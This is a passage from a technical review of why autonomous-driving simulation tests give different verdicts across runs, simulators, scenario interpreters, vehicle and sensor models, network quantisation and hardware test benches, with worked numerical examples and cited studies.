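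However, the second search used ten times as many simulations. At a rate of 19 failures per 1,000 single runs, running 10,000 different scenarios once each would have found about 190 failures with Pylot. Repeating runs is therefore an inefficient way to find failures, and is mainly useful for showing how often each one occurs. Flakiness also seems unlikely to explain the figures for CARLA's autopilot. Failures to keep clear of other vehicles rose from 0 to 645, although only 66 of 1,000 scenarios had changed verdict between runs in the first experiment.

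### Two studies of CARLA and MetaDrive

Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, define flakiness more broadly. They count the violations of each type, such as collisions with vehicles or red lights run, and call a scenario potentially flaky if any count differs across ten runs. A scenario in which the car hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others is potentially flaky by this definition, even though the test fails every time.

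In CARLA, 40 of 128 scenarios (31.3%) were potentially flaky. In MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator with simpler scenes, none of 200 were, and once the team reset the environment before each run, even the trajectories repeated exactly. The MetaDrive result shows that a driving simulator can be repeatable, but these figures can't be used to rank the two simulators because the driving systems and scenarios were different.

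In the flakiest CARLA scenario, the car passed through a street barrier in every run because of a software bug. Its behaviour looked the same each time, but the number of reported collisions ranged from zero to five. The team suspects a fault in the collision sensor. In another scenario, the driving itself varied between runs. The car met a red car at a four-way stop and either got through safely, hit it, became stuck, or became stuck and then collided with both the red car and a motorcycle.

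In their follow-up study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin used a newer release of CARLA and 220 routes of about 150 metres. They found that 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, compared with 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive. The rise from 31.3% does not show that CARLA became less repeatable, because the routes and safety rules also changed. Violation counts varied most for an added rule that penalises driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic, and second most for collisions with vehicles.

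The researchers compared the sensor data and driving commands from repeated runs step by step to find where the runs diverged. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor data. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, 58 of them in the first or second set. The researchers conclude that the main cause in both simulators is how the simulator sets up a scenario.

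This evidence shows when the runs first differ, but not why. It also reveals little about sources that act later in a run, because the runs have already diverged by then. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible mechanism. It reports that CARLA's pedestrians move at random even with the same seed, and that CARLA cannot place a pedestrian on an occupied spot. If one pedestrian wanders onto another's starting point, the run has fewer pedestrians than the scenario specifies. The pedestrians in Chance and colleagues' scenes were almost perfectly repeatable, but they had fixed routes.

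Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between runs in CARLA fell below 10% after 12 seconds. The drop is less drastic than it sounds because they multiply the similarity scores of all the steps together. Twelve seconds contain 240 sets of sensor data and 240 commands, so an average similarity of 99.5% per item would bring the product down to about 10%.

In each of the other 124 CARLA scenarios, the violation count was the same in all ten runs, even though the sensor data diverged. A verdict can therefore stay the same when the motion does not repeat exactly. Testers who compare simulators need a baseline for the specific result they are comparing, whether that is verdicts, distances or times.

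### Working with results that vary

As a rule of thumb, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios, with ten runs each, before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, this check takes about 25 hours. They also advise using the simulator's latest release and running any determinism tests included with it. The check will reveal widespread flakiness, but ten runs are too few to show that an individual scenario is repeatable. Foster and colleagues' CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each on average, so the 29 runs needed to detect a failure that occurs in one run out of ten would take more than six hours for a single scenario.

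Predicting which scenarios will give varying results can reduce the number of repeat runs needed. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a scenario's parameters and the scores of a single run, whether its scores would vary noticeably over ten runs. The classifiers reached F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 85% for CARLA's autopilot, 82% for Pylot and 96% for BeamNG. Comparing two runs gave F1 scores of 54%, 61% and 83%. For CARLA's autopilot, comparing two runs identified only 37% of the scenarios that varied noticeably over ten.

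A search that used such classifiers to decide which scenarios to repeat ran between 3,631 and 4,420 simulations instead of 10,000, although it found less extreme scores. However, producing the training data first took ten runs of each of 1,000 scenarios. A classifier is also expected to work only for the simulator and driving system that produced its training data.

With enough repeats, testers can compare failure rates instead of single pass/fail results. Three failures in ten runs in one simulator and five in ten in another are compatible with the same underlying rate (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.65), but three failures in 30 runs and 15 in 30 are not.

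Flaky failures are also difficult to debug. A standard technique, delta debugging, removes parts of a failing test and reruns it, keeping each shorter version that still fails, until nothing more can be removed. If the failure is flaky, one passing run does not show that the removed part was needed to cause the failure. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) therefore run a shortened test 30 times by default and apply two statistical checks, one that it fails about as often as the original or more often, and one that its failures resemble the original ones. A faster version of the method accepts a shortened test after one similar failure and uses the 30 runs only for doubtful cases and the final result.

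Valle and colleagues tried this on a lift-dispatching system and on a small camera-guided robot in the Gazebo simulator. In both, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. With the faster version, the robot's shortened tests reproduced the failure in every run in the median case on two of three circuits. On the third, they did so in more than 80% of runs. They suggest that longer simulations give runs more chances to diverge for reasons unrelated to the fault.

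If the same is true of cars, a shortened scenario would be better to run in a second simulator, because less of any disagreement between the simulators would come from chance. Nobody seems to have tested this. Shortening also changes the test, since the robot starts from a recorded position and heading partway round the circuit instead of driving there.

### What repeatability cannot settle

Making a simulator repeatable can hide information. A fully deterministic CARLA would produce the same one of the four possible outcomes every time it ran the four-way stop. If that outcome happened to be safe, the tester could find out how close the car was to a collision only by deliberately varying something, such as the random seed or the red car's starting position.

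Repeatable results can still be wrong. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, which is how closely repeated runs agree, from accuracy, which is how closely they match a reference such as the real world. Fixed time steps, fixed random seeds and a lightly loaded computer improve only precision.

Two perfectly repeatable simulators can therefore still disagree. If a car strays 2.1 metres in every run in simulator A and 2.3 metres in every run in simulator B, it always passes the 2.2-metre limit for lane keeping in A and always fails it in B. Each simulator's own mismatch rate is zero, and (p − q)² is 1. Rerunning the test would not reduce this disagreement, because all of it comes from differences in how the two simulators represent the road, the sensors or the car.

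## The view that the scenario and the models are never quite the same

One explanation for such disagreement is that simulators given the same scenario file don't run exactly the same test. Each simulator interprets the file itself and supplies its own vehicle, pedestrians, sensors and clock. Testers should therefore expect some verdicts to differ, and it is useful to find out which of these differences caused each disagreement.

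### What a scenario file contains

The usual format for exchanging scenarios is OpenSCENARIO, from the standards body ASAM. It has two branches, an XML file format (1.x) last updated in May 2026 and a programming language (2.x) that reached version 2.2.0 in March 2026 (ASAM, 2026).

An XML file points to a separate road map, lists the road users and sets out a storyboard of events. Each event has a trigger and one or more actions, such as "when the car is within 20 metres, the pedestrian starts walking". ASAM's *7.6 Conditions and triggers* defines a trigger as one or more groups of conditions, and the trigger fires when every condition in at least one group is true. The tool checks the conditions at discrete moments. A condition may also have a "rising edge", which means that it counts only when it changes from false to true:

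C(tₖ) = L(tₖ) and not L(tₖ₋₁)

Here L is the underlying test, such as "distance below 20 metres", and tₖ is the time of the current check. At the first check there is no earlier value of L, so a condition with an edge is always false.

This rule can make two tools behave differently. ASAM's *Clarify start time of simulation*, an issue report about the standard, notes that most examples for the format use the condition "time greater than zero" with a rising edge. If a tool first checks the condition at time zero, the comparison is false, then becomes true one millisecond later, and the event starts. If a tool first checks at one millisecond, the comparison is already true. The tool has to return false on that first check, and because the comparison stays true afterward, there is no rising edge and the event never starts. If the event is a pedestrian stepping into the road, the car in the second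 tool passes the test without ever encountering the pedestrian.

Much of what decides a test's result lies outside the scenario file. ASAM's *Introduction* to the XML standard excludes driver behaviour models, advanced vehicle dynamics and test verdicts. A file can specify rain, but ASAM does not specify how a simulator should interpret it, so one tool may only darken the image while another also reduces the road's grip. According to ASAM's *7.2 Storyboard and entities*, vehicles and pedestrians can move under a user-assigned controller or a default one. ASAM (2022) states that neither branch guarantees exact reproducibility across tools, because so many implementation details can affect the result.

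Other engineers choose OpenSCENARIO because they expect it to make tests reproducible. *BA-TRACE* (2026), a method for reconstructing traces of what a vehicle's software did during a test, uses OpenSCENARIO 1.x to keep scenarios portable and to define events with precise timing and positions. This is compatible with ASAM's warning if "portable" means that a second tool can load the file and produce the same kind of encounter. The cars' positions may still differ by more than half a metre between the two tools, and even a smaller difference can change the verdict.

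### One file, several readings

Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021), in *The ConScenD Dataset*, turned drone recordings of German motorways into test scenarios for automated lane keeping. They wanted the scenarios to run in both CARLA and esmini, a lightweight player for OpenSCENARIO files. The two tools interpret the sign of a relative lane number in opposite ways. These numbers set the other car's starting lane and the lane it moves into. With the wrong sign, a car meant to cut in from the left would start on the right, or a car beside the tested vehicle would move away from it.

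CARLA 0.9.10 also did not support some of the attributes in the files. It accepted a target lane only relative to the vehicle changing lanes, and the team had to replace sinusoidal lane changes, which start and end gently, with linear ones. They eventually generated a separate file for each tool.

The change in the path's shape can affect a test. After a fraction u of the manoeuvre, a car moving across a lane of width W has shifted sideways by W·u on the linear path and by W(1 − cos πu)/2 on the sinusoidal one. If a car 1.8 metres wide changes between lanes 3.5 metres wide, over 60 metres at 15 m/s, its side crosses the lane marking after 0.97 seconds on the linear path and 1.31 seconds on the sinusoidal one. The tested car would have a third of a second more warning in CARLA.

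Neither shape quite matches the paths the recorded drivers took. Tenbrock and colleagues compared the recordings with the cut-ins in esmini, which follows the specified curves exactly, and found an average root-mean-square error of 0.40 metres in sideways position.

Other documentation shows similar gaps. ScenarioRunner's *OpenSCENARIO Support* covers the program that runs these files in CARLA, and TIER IV's *OpenSCENARIO Support* covers an interpreter for testing the Autoware driving software.

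| Feature of the file | ScenarioRunner | TIER IV's interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Target of a lane change | Only a lane relative to the moving vehicle | Only an absolute lane |
| Sinusoidal lane change | Every lane change is linear | Stops with an error |
| Trigger based on TTC | Supported | Not supported |
| Weather | Only at the start of a run | Not supported |

No single lane-change instruction works in both simulators. ScenarioRunner ignores the vehicle dimensions, axles and performance limits in the file. It uses the CARLA model with the matching name or, if there is none, a default vehicle of the same category. Unlike an error, this substitution doesn't alert the tester.

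ScenarioRunner's distance trigger also does not support the option to measure the free space between two vehicles. Without it, a tool measures the distance between the vehicles' reference points. For two identical cars 4.5 metres long, one behind the other, this distance is 4.5 metres longer than the gap between their bumpers. A trigger meant to fire at a 10-metre gap would therefore fire when the gap is 5.5 metres.

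ASAM's advice for companies that exchange scenarios allows for such differences. In its *B.13 Workflows for test engineers*, the receiving company imports the file, compares its simulation output with the sender's and reports back, since both matches and differences can be valuable.

### What the newer language changes

In OpenSCENARIO 2.x, an author can write an abstract scenario, specifying what must happen and leaving the tool to choose the details. For example, the author might require a lorry to overtake and cut in 10 to 20 metres ahead of the car. One tool may choose 10 metres and another 20, and both would be correct. ASAM notes that the more abstract a scenario is, the less likely another user is to reproduce it exactly.

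*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that turns an abstract scenario into a concrete one. The tool also generates a monitor that checks during the run whether the scenario still meets the original description. The monitor would detect if the lorry never cuts in, but it would accept both the 10-metre and the 20-metre versions, although the 10-metre version is much harder for the tested car.

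*Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) describes a compiler that converts a script in the new language into a behaviour tree, a structure of actions and checks that the program works through at every simulation step. The follow-up, *OSC2Runner* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026), describes another compiler for CARLA and measures how the vehicles move. Gamage and Gamage argue that older interpreters often check distances too rarely and make vehicles jump to a commanded speed. Their compiler checks distances at every step and uses the throttle and brakes to reach the speed.

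This should make CARLA follow a script more faithfully, but it doesn't affect how another simulator interprets the same script. Some instructions also still depend on a number set in the tool. For example, one test script tells a car travelling at 80 km/h to stop with a "smooth" profile but doesn't specify a braking rate. OSC2Runner limits the braking to 2.5 m/s², and the car stopped in 95.2 metres. A compiler with a limit of 3 m/s² would stop it in about 82 metres. Both papers also list pedestrian intent, right of way at junctions and probabilistic weather among the areas that need further work.

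### How a small difference changes a verdict

Suppose two tools read a file in exactly the same way but use slightly different models of the car. The car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a pedestrian standing 16 metres ahead, and the test requires it to stop with at least 1 metre to spare. If the brakes act after a delay τ and then slow the car at a constant rate a, the stopping distance from speed v is

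d = vτ + v²/(2a).

| Braking | Delay | Stopping distance | Remaining gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | None | 14.1 m | 1.9 m | Pass |
| 8 m/s² | 0.1 s | 15.6 m | 0.4 m | Fail |
| 7 m/s² | None | 16.1 m | None (hits the pedestrian at 1 m/s) | Fail |

With no delay, the car must brake at 7.5 m/s² or more to pass. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it can still pass with a delay of up to about 0.06 seconds. In a simulation with steps of 0.05 seconds, it therefore passes with a delay of one step but fails with two.

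The same differences would often not change the verdict. With the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, all three versions pass, and at 12 metres all three fail. The added delay changes the verdict only if the pedestrian starts between about 15.1 and 16.6 metres away. A random sample of scenarios would contain few such cases, but a search for failures tends to produce scenarios near the boundary between passing and failing. Sorokin and colleagues saw the same pattern in their lane-keeping tests, where the roads flagged by a classifier trained to predict disagreement between simulators lay between the failing and the passing ones.

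### Vehicle motion, tyres and brakes

A common simple model of a car is the kinematic bicycle, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. Let x and y be the position of the rear axle, θ the heading, v the speed, δ the steering angle, a the acceleration and L the wheelbase (the distance between the axles). Then

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ

dv/dt = a.

The car follows a curve with curvature tan δ / L, where δ is the steering angle and L is the wheelbase. On the 70-metre road from the first comparison, the tightest bend has a curvature of 0.24 per metre. A car with a wheelbase of 2.5 metres needs a steering angle of 31 degrees to follow it. If a simulator limits the steering angle to 25 degrees, the car can reach a curvature of only 0.19 per metre and will run wide, whatever the driving software commands.

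Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in Udacity had less steering capability than the cars in Donkey and BeamNG. They suspect this caused many of the failures that occurred only in Udacity. Yet on the 70-metre road, Udacity's car was the only one that stayed in its lane, so weak steering cannot explain all the differences between the simulators.

The kinematic bicycle model also assumes that the wheels never slip sideways. Following a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 15 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R, or 11.25 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can usually provide on dry asphalt. The bicycle model would still follow the bend, while a car with a realistic tyre model would slide outwards. On gentle bends, the two models would give nearly the same results.

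More detailed simulators calculate the forces on the car. Rigid-body simulators such as Udacity and Donkey treat the car as one solid mass, while BeamNG models it as a soft body made of many small masses joined by springs and dampers. Under these two methods, the car can respond differently to the same steering command and so follow a different path. Its body can also tilt differently, which changes the images from any camera mounted on it and can also affect the test result.

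Physics may explain only part of the difference between simulators. Sorokin and colleagues found that BeamNG worked best with Donkey for two of their driving systems and with Udacity for the third. They suggest that BeamNG and Donkey expose control faults because they combine soft-body and rigid-body physics, and that BeamNG and Udacity expose perception faults because their rendering and camera models differ. However, BeamNG and Udacity also combine soft-body and rigid-body physics, so that contrast can't explain why the two pairs performed differently.

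Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, took 6,122 lane-keeping tests from a large BeamNG dataset and trained classifiers to predict which ones failed. The classifiers did best when they had both the road's shape and the car's recorded motion. This is only weak evidence about vehicle models, because the tests came from a single simulator and the motion of a car that leaves its lane already reveals much of the result.

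Tyre and brake models affect the test verdict mainly by changing the stopping distance. In OSC2Runner's braking tests, a car in CARLA braked as hard as possible from 80 km/h. The table compares its stopping distance with the distance calculated as v²/(2a), where v is the initial speed and a is the peak deceleration.

| Road | Peak deceleration | Distance by formula | Distance in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
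| Dry | 12.0 m/s² | 20.6 m | 28.3 m |
| Wet, friction coefficient 0.4 | 3.5 m/s² | 70.5 m | 125.4 m |

The formula assumes that the car brakes at the peak rate throughout. The distances in CARLA correspond to average decelerations of only 8.7 and 2.0 m/s². A simulator that applied the peak rate throughout would therefore stop the car 55 metres sooner on the wet road.

Gamage and Gamage attribute the gap to delays in the brakes, weight transfer, tyre slip and hydroplaning, and treat it as a sign of high fidelity, but they did not compare CARLA's results with a real car's. A deceleration of 12 m/s² would need a friction coefficient of about 1.2, and ordinary road tyres seldom exceed 1. The longer distances show that CARLA's model is more complicated than the formula, but not that it is more accurate.

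### Pedestrians and other traffic

A pedestrian model can change the test result by changing when the pedestrian reaches the car's path. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 metres to the side of the path and walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. If the simulator starts the pedestrian at full speed, the pedestrian reaches the path after 2 seconds. If the pedestrian takes half a second to reach that speed, they arrive a quarter of a second later, when a car travelling at 15 m/s is 3.75 metres further along. This difference could turn a collision into a near miss, or the reverse. The way a simulated pedestrian walks can also affect whether a vision system recognises it, which may be a factor in the PeVi results.

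Traffic that reacts to the tested car adds another difference. ASAM's *6.6 Controllers* allows a road user's controller to be part of the simulator or to come from an external file, and to respond to the road and other traffic. If the tested car brakes slightly later in one simulator, a reactive driver beside it may go first instead of giving way.

One remedy is to move the driver model between simulators along with the scenario. Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, packaged a simulated driver as a single software component and ran it unchanged in OpenPASS, CARLA and CarMaker. The component calculates the driver's target acceleration and curvature. It can then pass these to the simulator's own vehicle model, or calculate the new position itself with a built-in single-track model, the type that includes the kinematic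 bicycle. The second option should remove the disagreement caused by different vehicle models.

Geller and colleagues report consistent behaviour in all three simulators, but they give detailed results only for OpenPASS and describe the behaviour in the other two as qualitatively similar. They warn that the time steps and dynamics inside each simulator can still change the exact results. Their driver receives the positions of lanes and vehicles directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test whether a system that relies on camera images would behave consistently.

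### Cameras, lidar and radar

Sensor models affect the test result by changing what the driving software detects, and when. For example, a camera's field of view changes how large a pedestrian appears in the image. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away is about 37 pixels high in an image 1,000 pixels wide if the camera covers 60 degrees, but only about 21 pixels high if it covers 90 degrees. Differences in exposure, lens distortion, motion blur and noise can also affect detection.

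Radar models need a value for how strongly each object reflects the signal. The strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so halving a pedestrian's reflectivity shortens the detection range by about 16%. If one simulator's radar detects a pedestrian at 60 metres, a model with half the reflectivity would detect the same pedestrian at about 50 metres. At 15 m/s, the detection would come more than 0.6 seconds later, six times the delay that caused a failure in the braking example.

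The best evidence for this view concerns lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) rebuilt recorded drives in simulation. They ran the same driving system on the real lidar data and on several versions of the simulated data, then compared what it detected, predicted and planned.

A lidar pulse that hits the edge of one object and then another object returns more than one echo. These secondary echoes made up only about 5% of the long-range lidar's points, but adding them to the simulation made the driving system behave substantially more like it did with real data. In one example, leaving them out made the object detector fail, and the system planned an unsafe path.

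The pattern and timing of the scan mattered too. Many simulators, including CARLA, space the laser beams evenly, but most real lidars do not, and even spacing made the system's behaviour match its behaviour with real lidar less closely. A spinning lidar also takes about 0.1 seconds per turn. A vehicle moving at 15 m/s covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the vehicle can look stretched or compressed in the scan. Manivasagam and colleagues found it critical to model this movement.

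Adding a realistic effect did not always make the simulated lidar data match real data better. Real lidars get no return from some pulses, but removing points to imitate this made the match worse on average. Removing points and also correcting the positions of the remaining ones gave the largest improvement in that set of tests. A tester therefore can't tell which of two lidar models is better by counting the effects each one includes. The study compared simulation with reality, but two simulators that handle these effects differently would also give the driving software different data.

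### Why a network may react to details that people ignore

People recognise a lane in a photograph, a cartoon or a video game. A neural network instead learns whatever patterns of pixels helped it give the right answer on its training images. These may include the texture of the asphalt or the shape of the horizon, which another simulator may draw differently. The network can then misread a road that looks clear to a person.

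Differences too faint for people to notice can also add up. Suppose one unit in a network sums 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01. If every pixel becomes brighter by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the unit's output rises by 1. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the output by only about 0.01. A rendering engine changes many pixels in a consistent way, so its effect may not cancel. Real networks have positive and negative weights and often adjust for overall brightness, which makes them less sensitive to a uniform change than this example. They are not necessarily less sensitive to a change in texture or shadows.

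Such a shift changes the car's path in a lane-keeping system that maps images directly to steering angles, and it can make a system like PeVi miss something it would otherwise detect.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

Some newer simulators use neural rendering, in which a network reconstructs a real street from recorded sensor data and produces views of it from new positions. Manivasagam and colleagues found that the method of reconstruction affects the driving system. A neural reconstruction matched real data more closely than their baseline, which built the background from small surface patches collected from lidar scans. Overall, the neural reconstruction also did better than a model of the road surface alone.

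That comparison covers only lidar and the original drives. A tested car may leave the recorded path, and the network then has to fill in views that no sensor recorded. Two networks could fill them in differently, and the differences are likely to be greatest far from that path, which is often where failures occur.

World models go further by using a single network to predict the next sensor images from the previous ones and the car's commands. The network replaces the vehicle dynamics f, the sensor model h and the other traffic. A tester can't look up the simulated car's wheelbase or tyre friction, and two world models trained on different drives may produce different braking distances and different pedestrians. The possibility of such differences follows from how the models work, but measuring how often they change a verdict would take the same kind of paired tests as for conventional simulators.

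### Time steps and messages

Step size affects when events begin. If a pedestrian should start walking when a car travelling at 15 m/s is 20 metres away, the car can be up to 0.75 metres past that point before a simulator with steps of 0.05 seconds detects this. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the car can be up to 1.5 metres past.

In OSC2Runner, for example, one script tells the car to swerve when the gap to a lorry falls below 12 metres, but the recorded swerve began at 11.71 metres. The gap was closing at about 2.8 m/s at the scripted speeds, so the swerve began roughly two steps of 0.05 seconds late. In the same scenario, the car took 0.1 seconds to respond to a signal that the lorry had stopped. Gamage and Gamage call this nearly instantaneous, but a delay of the same length was enough to cause a failure in the braking example. OSC2Runner's delay affected scripted vehicles, so in a real test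 it would change the situation the driving software faces, not the software's own reaction time.

Other tools have delays by design. Eclipse openPASS's *Dynamics_Scenario* explains that an action set in one time step appears in the simulation output only from the next step, because the program synchronises all states at the end of each step.

The length of the time step also affects the calculated motion. In the braking example, a simple simulator might move the car at its old speed during each step and then reduce the speed. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the car would stop in 14.4 metres, compared with 14.1 metres from the formula. If the simulator reduced the speed first, the car would stop in 13.7 metres. Many simulators use smaller steps or better methods for their physics, which reduce this error. Testers can check for it by halving the step and running the scenario again.

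Messages between the simulator and the driving software can also arrive late or go missing, as in the PeVi experiment. If the delay is constant, the test is repeatable but the car always brakes late.

### Two disagreements that researchers examined by hand

Sorokin and colleagues examined two kinds of disagreement in their lane-keeping tests. One involved DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. In BeamNG, the car sometimes moved into the left lane on a road segment shorter than 15 metres that led into a left turn, then stayed there and failed the test. In the example they show, the car in Donkey kept to its lane on the same road.

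The other involved TCP, a network that predicts both a path and driving commands. On a short, sharp left turn followed by a sharp right turn, the car in Donkey and Udacity went straight on at the left turn to line up with the road beyond the right turn. The researchers suggest that the network treated this later stretch of road, already visible, as a direct continuation of its path. The car stayed in its lane with the other combinations of simulator and driving system.

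They also noticed that with all three driving systems, cars in BeamNG often moved into the left lane near the end of the road, after a sharp bend. This might be because the road stops there, but it did not happen in Donkey or Udacity, so they suggest that differences in rendering may play a part.

These explanations concern what the network sees, but for the disagreements in general, the researchers conjecture that vehicle dynamics influenced the results. They tested neither explanation. Two simple experiments could help to separate them. The first would send the same recorded steering and throttle commands to the car in each simulator, to show how far the paths differ because of vehicle dynamics alone. The second would place the car at the same points on the road in each simulator and compare the network's steering angles, to show the effect of the images.

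Sorokin and colleagues recommend defining the vehicle's characteristics as part of the scenario. For lane keeping, the wheelbase, the steering limit and the delay between a command and the wheels' response would be a sensible start. The tool also has to use these values, and ScenarioRunner ignores some of them even when they are in the file. Matching the cars would not remove the differences in rendering that may have sent BeamNG's car into the left lane.

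## How results change between software, hardware and vehicle tests

A verdict can also change within one simulator when a real component replaces part of the simulation. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries. Nearly all of them described testing that moves from models to software, then to hardware and complete vehicles, and returns to earlier levels as the software changes. Each new level adds something the previous one left out, such as the rounding in compiled code, the time a chip takes to run a neural network or the noise in a real camera.

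The test case itself may also change between stages. dSPACE, a company that sells test benches, warns that steps specific to one bench easily end up in a test case without anyone noticing. For instance, a hardware test might wait two seconds for the control unit to start before the traffic moves. On a software bench, where the driving software is ready at once, the same script could let the car set off two seconds before the traffic and never encounter the pedestrian.

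### From a model to compiled code

At the model level, the driving logic is a set of equations or a block diagram. A computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, and the results serve as reference values for later levels, as *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) describes. At the software level, executable code replaces the model.

That code may use a different number format. Floating-point numbers keep roughly the same relative precision whether they are large or small. Fixed-point numbers, which take less computation, are evenly spaced. Suppose a cruise controller corrects a lasting speed error by adding 0.1 × error × time step to its acceleration command at every step. With an error of 0.2 m/s and steps of 0.01 seconds, it adds 0.0002 m/s² per step, or 0.2 m/s² over ten seconds. A fixed-point format with a spacing of 1/1024 rounds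 each addition to zero, so the correction never builds up and the car could stay 0.2 m/s too slow for the whole test.

*Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio, 2023) describes a similar mistake, taken from a small drone's bug reports. The code converted a motor command between 0 and 1 into a whole number, which always came out as zero, so the drone never took off. A test of the mathematical model alone could not have found this mistake because it existed only in the code.

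### Converted and compressed neural networks

Developers usually train a driving network on powerful computers and then convert it for the chip in the car. An engineer told Song and colleagues in an interview that a network built in a framework such as PyTorch may behave differently after this conversion. Companies respond by doing dedicated integration work and then repeating the simulation tests. The interviews don't show how often behavior changes, but two studies from 2026 measured how often a network's output changes on individual inputs.

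Conversion alone seems to change very little. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports 34 strict conversions that kept standard 32-bit numbers, none of which changed any decisions. The default settings of NVIDIA's conversion tool TensorRT, which allow slightly less precise arithmetic, changed one network's decisions on 9 of 7,854 images (0.11%).

Compressing a network to 8-bit integers has a much larger effect. This format stores each value x as the whole number nearest to x/s, where s is a scale that engineers set by running a small calibration sample through the network. Repeating the compression with a different sample therefore produces a measurably different network. Two versions of one network, calibrated on different samples of 256 inputs, gave different results on 3.4% of images, and two versions of a second network did so on 4.2%. Each version differed from the original network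 about as often.

The same 8-bit network can give different answers on different chips. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran an image classifier with the same scales on several processors and compared them in pairs. With 32-bit numbers, every pair agreed on all 1,000 images. With 8-bit numbers, pairs that used the same routine for integer arithmetic still agreed on all 1,000, but pairs that used different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. The processors add up the integer products exactly, but then rescale the sum and round it to eight bits, and one may round 12.5 to 12 while another rounds it to 13.

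Overall accuracy stayed the same because the changes corrected about as many answers as they made wrong, so a standard accuracy report would not reveal the difference. One chip maker's accelerator did not use the scales that came with the network, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. A quick check on the chip would expose that failure, but a 4% disagreement is easier to miss.

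These figures do not imply a 4% change in driving verdicts. At 20 images per second, a 4% rate means one changed answer every 1.25 seconds on average, and the car usually gets another chance with the next image, 0.05 seconds later. However, successive images look alike, so one wrong answer may last for many frames. Also, Shin's classifier sorts photographs into categories and does not steer a car.

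The effect varies in tests closer to driving. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covers traffic-sign recognition on a small computer for vehicles. Converting the network with TensorRT made the whole program 9.8% faster but lowered classification precision by about 3 percentage points, so the researchers used the unconverted version for their main results.

### Computing time and message delays

Compression is mainly meant to make a network run faster, but its speed also depends on the chip. In Shin's tests, the 8-bit network ran 2.1 times faster than the 32-bit one on one processor and 1.76 times slower on another. The production driving model in *TuringPAI* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, produces 12 new paths per second on a computer in the car, so a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 1.25 metres between one path and the next.

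Software tests often leave out this computing time. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulator waits for the driving software, so a network that needs a second per image gets the same result as one that responds immediately. This mode helps make runs repeatable, but it also removes slow computing as a real cause of failure.

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a way to put the delay back. The program times each decision. If the driving model is slow enough to miss n updates, the car keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake commands for the next n + 1 frames. With frames of 0.05 seconds, two missed updates keep the car on old commands for 0.15 seconds. In the braking example from the previous section, any delay above about 0.06 seconds turned a pass into a fail. The timing is realistic only if the model runs on a computer as fast as the one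 in the car.

A hardware bench includes the car's computer, or one like it. On the bench in *FaultGene* (2026), a workstation runs CARLA and streams camera images over Ethernet to a small embedded NVIDIA computer. That computer processes 10 images per second from each camera and sends 100 control commands per second, so about ten commands in a row are based on the same images.

The average delay can be a poor guide to how a test will turn out. According to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026), rare long delays often determine whether a racing car stays stable. Suppose the driving software usually responds within 0.04 seconds but takes 0.15 seconds once every 100 decisions. At 20 decisions per second, a long delay occurs about every five seconds, and chance determines whether one occurs just as a pedestrian steps out. The same test can then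 pass on one run and fail on another on the same bench, even if the simulator behaves identically each time. One tester told Song and colleagues about critical failures that appeared only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions.

Other programs on the same computer can add to the delay. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes a test bench for a car's central computer, with a real camera that takes five images per second. The emergency brake took longer to respond when a car-following function was also running, which a test of the emergency brake alone would not have shown.

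Messages between control units also add delay. Suppose a brake request passes through two unsynchronised units that each send messages every 20 milliseconds. The request may wait from 0 to 40 milliseconds, depending on when it arrives. The car would still pass the earlier braking test with a 40-millisecond wait, but it would fail if the driving software added another 50 milliseconds.

A virtual control unit, which runs the unit's final software on a simulated processor with simulated memory and connections, is a possible compromise between software and hardware tests. *Toward Automated Virtual Electronic Control Unit (ECU) Twins* (2026) recommends it for testing before the hardware is available, and stresses that safety arguments for driver assistance depend on limits to the total delay. However, a simulated processor may not reproduce delays correctly, and it did not in Mandrioli and colleagues'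 drone experiments.

### Ten faults in a drone at three test levels

On a hardware bench, the simulator passes its signals to the real electronics at some point in the processing chain, and the test skips everything before that point. If the simulator sends a finished list of objects, the test does not cover the camera, the software that reads it or the object detector.

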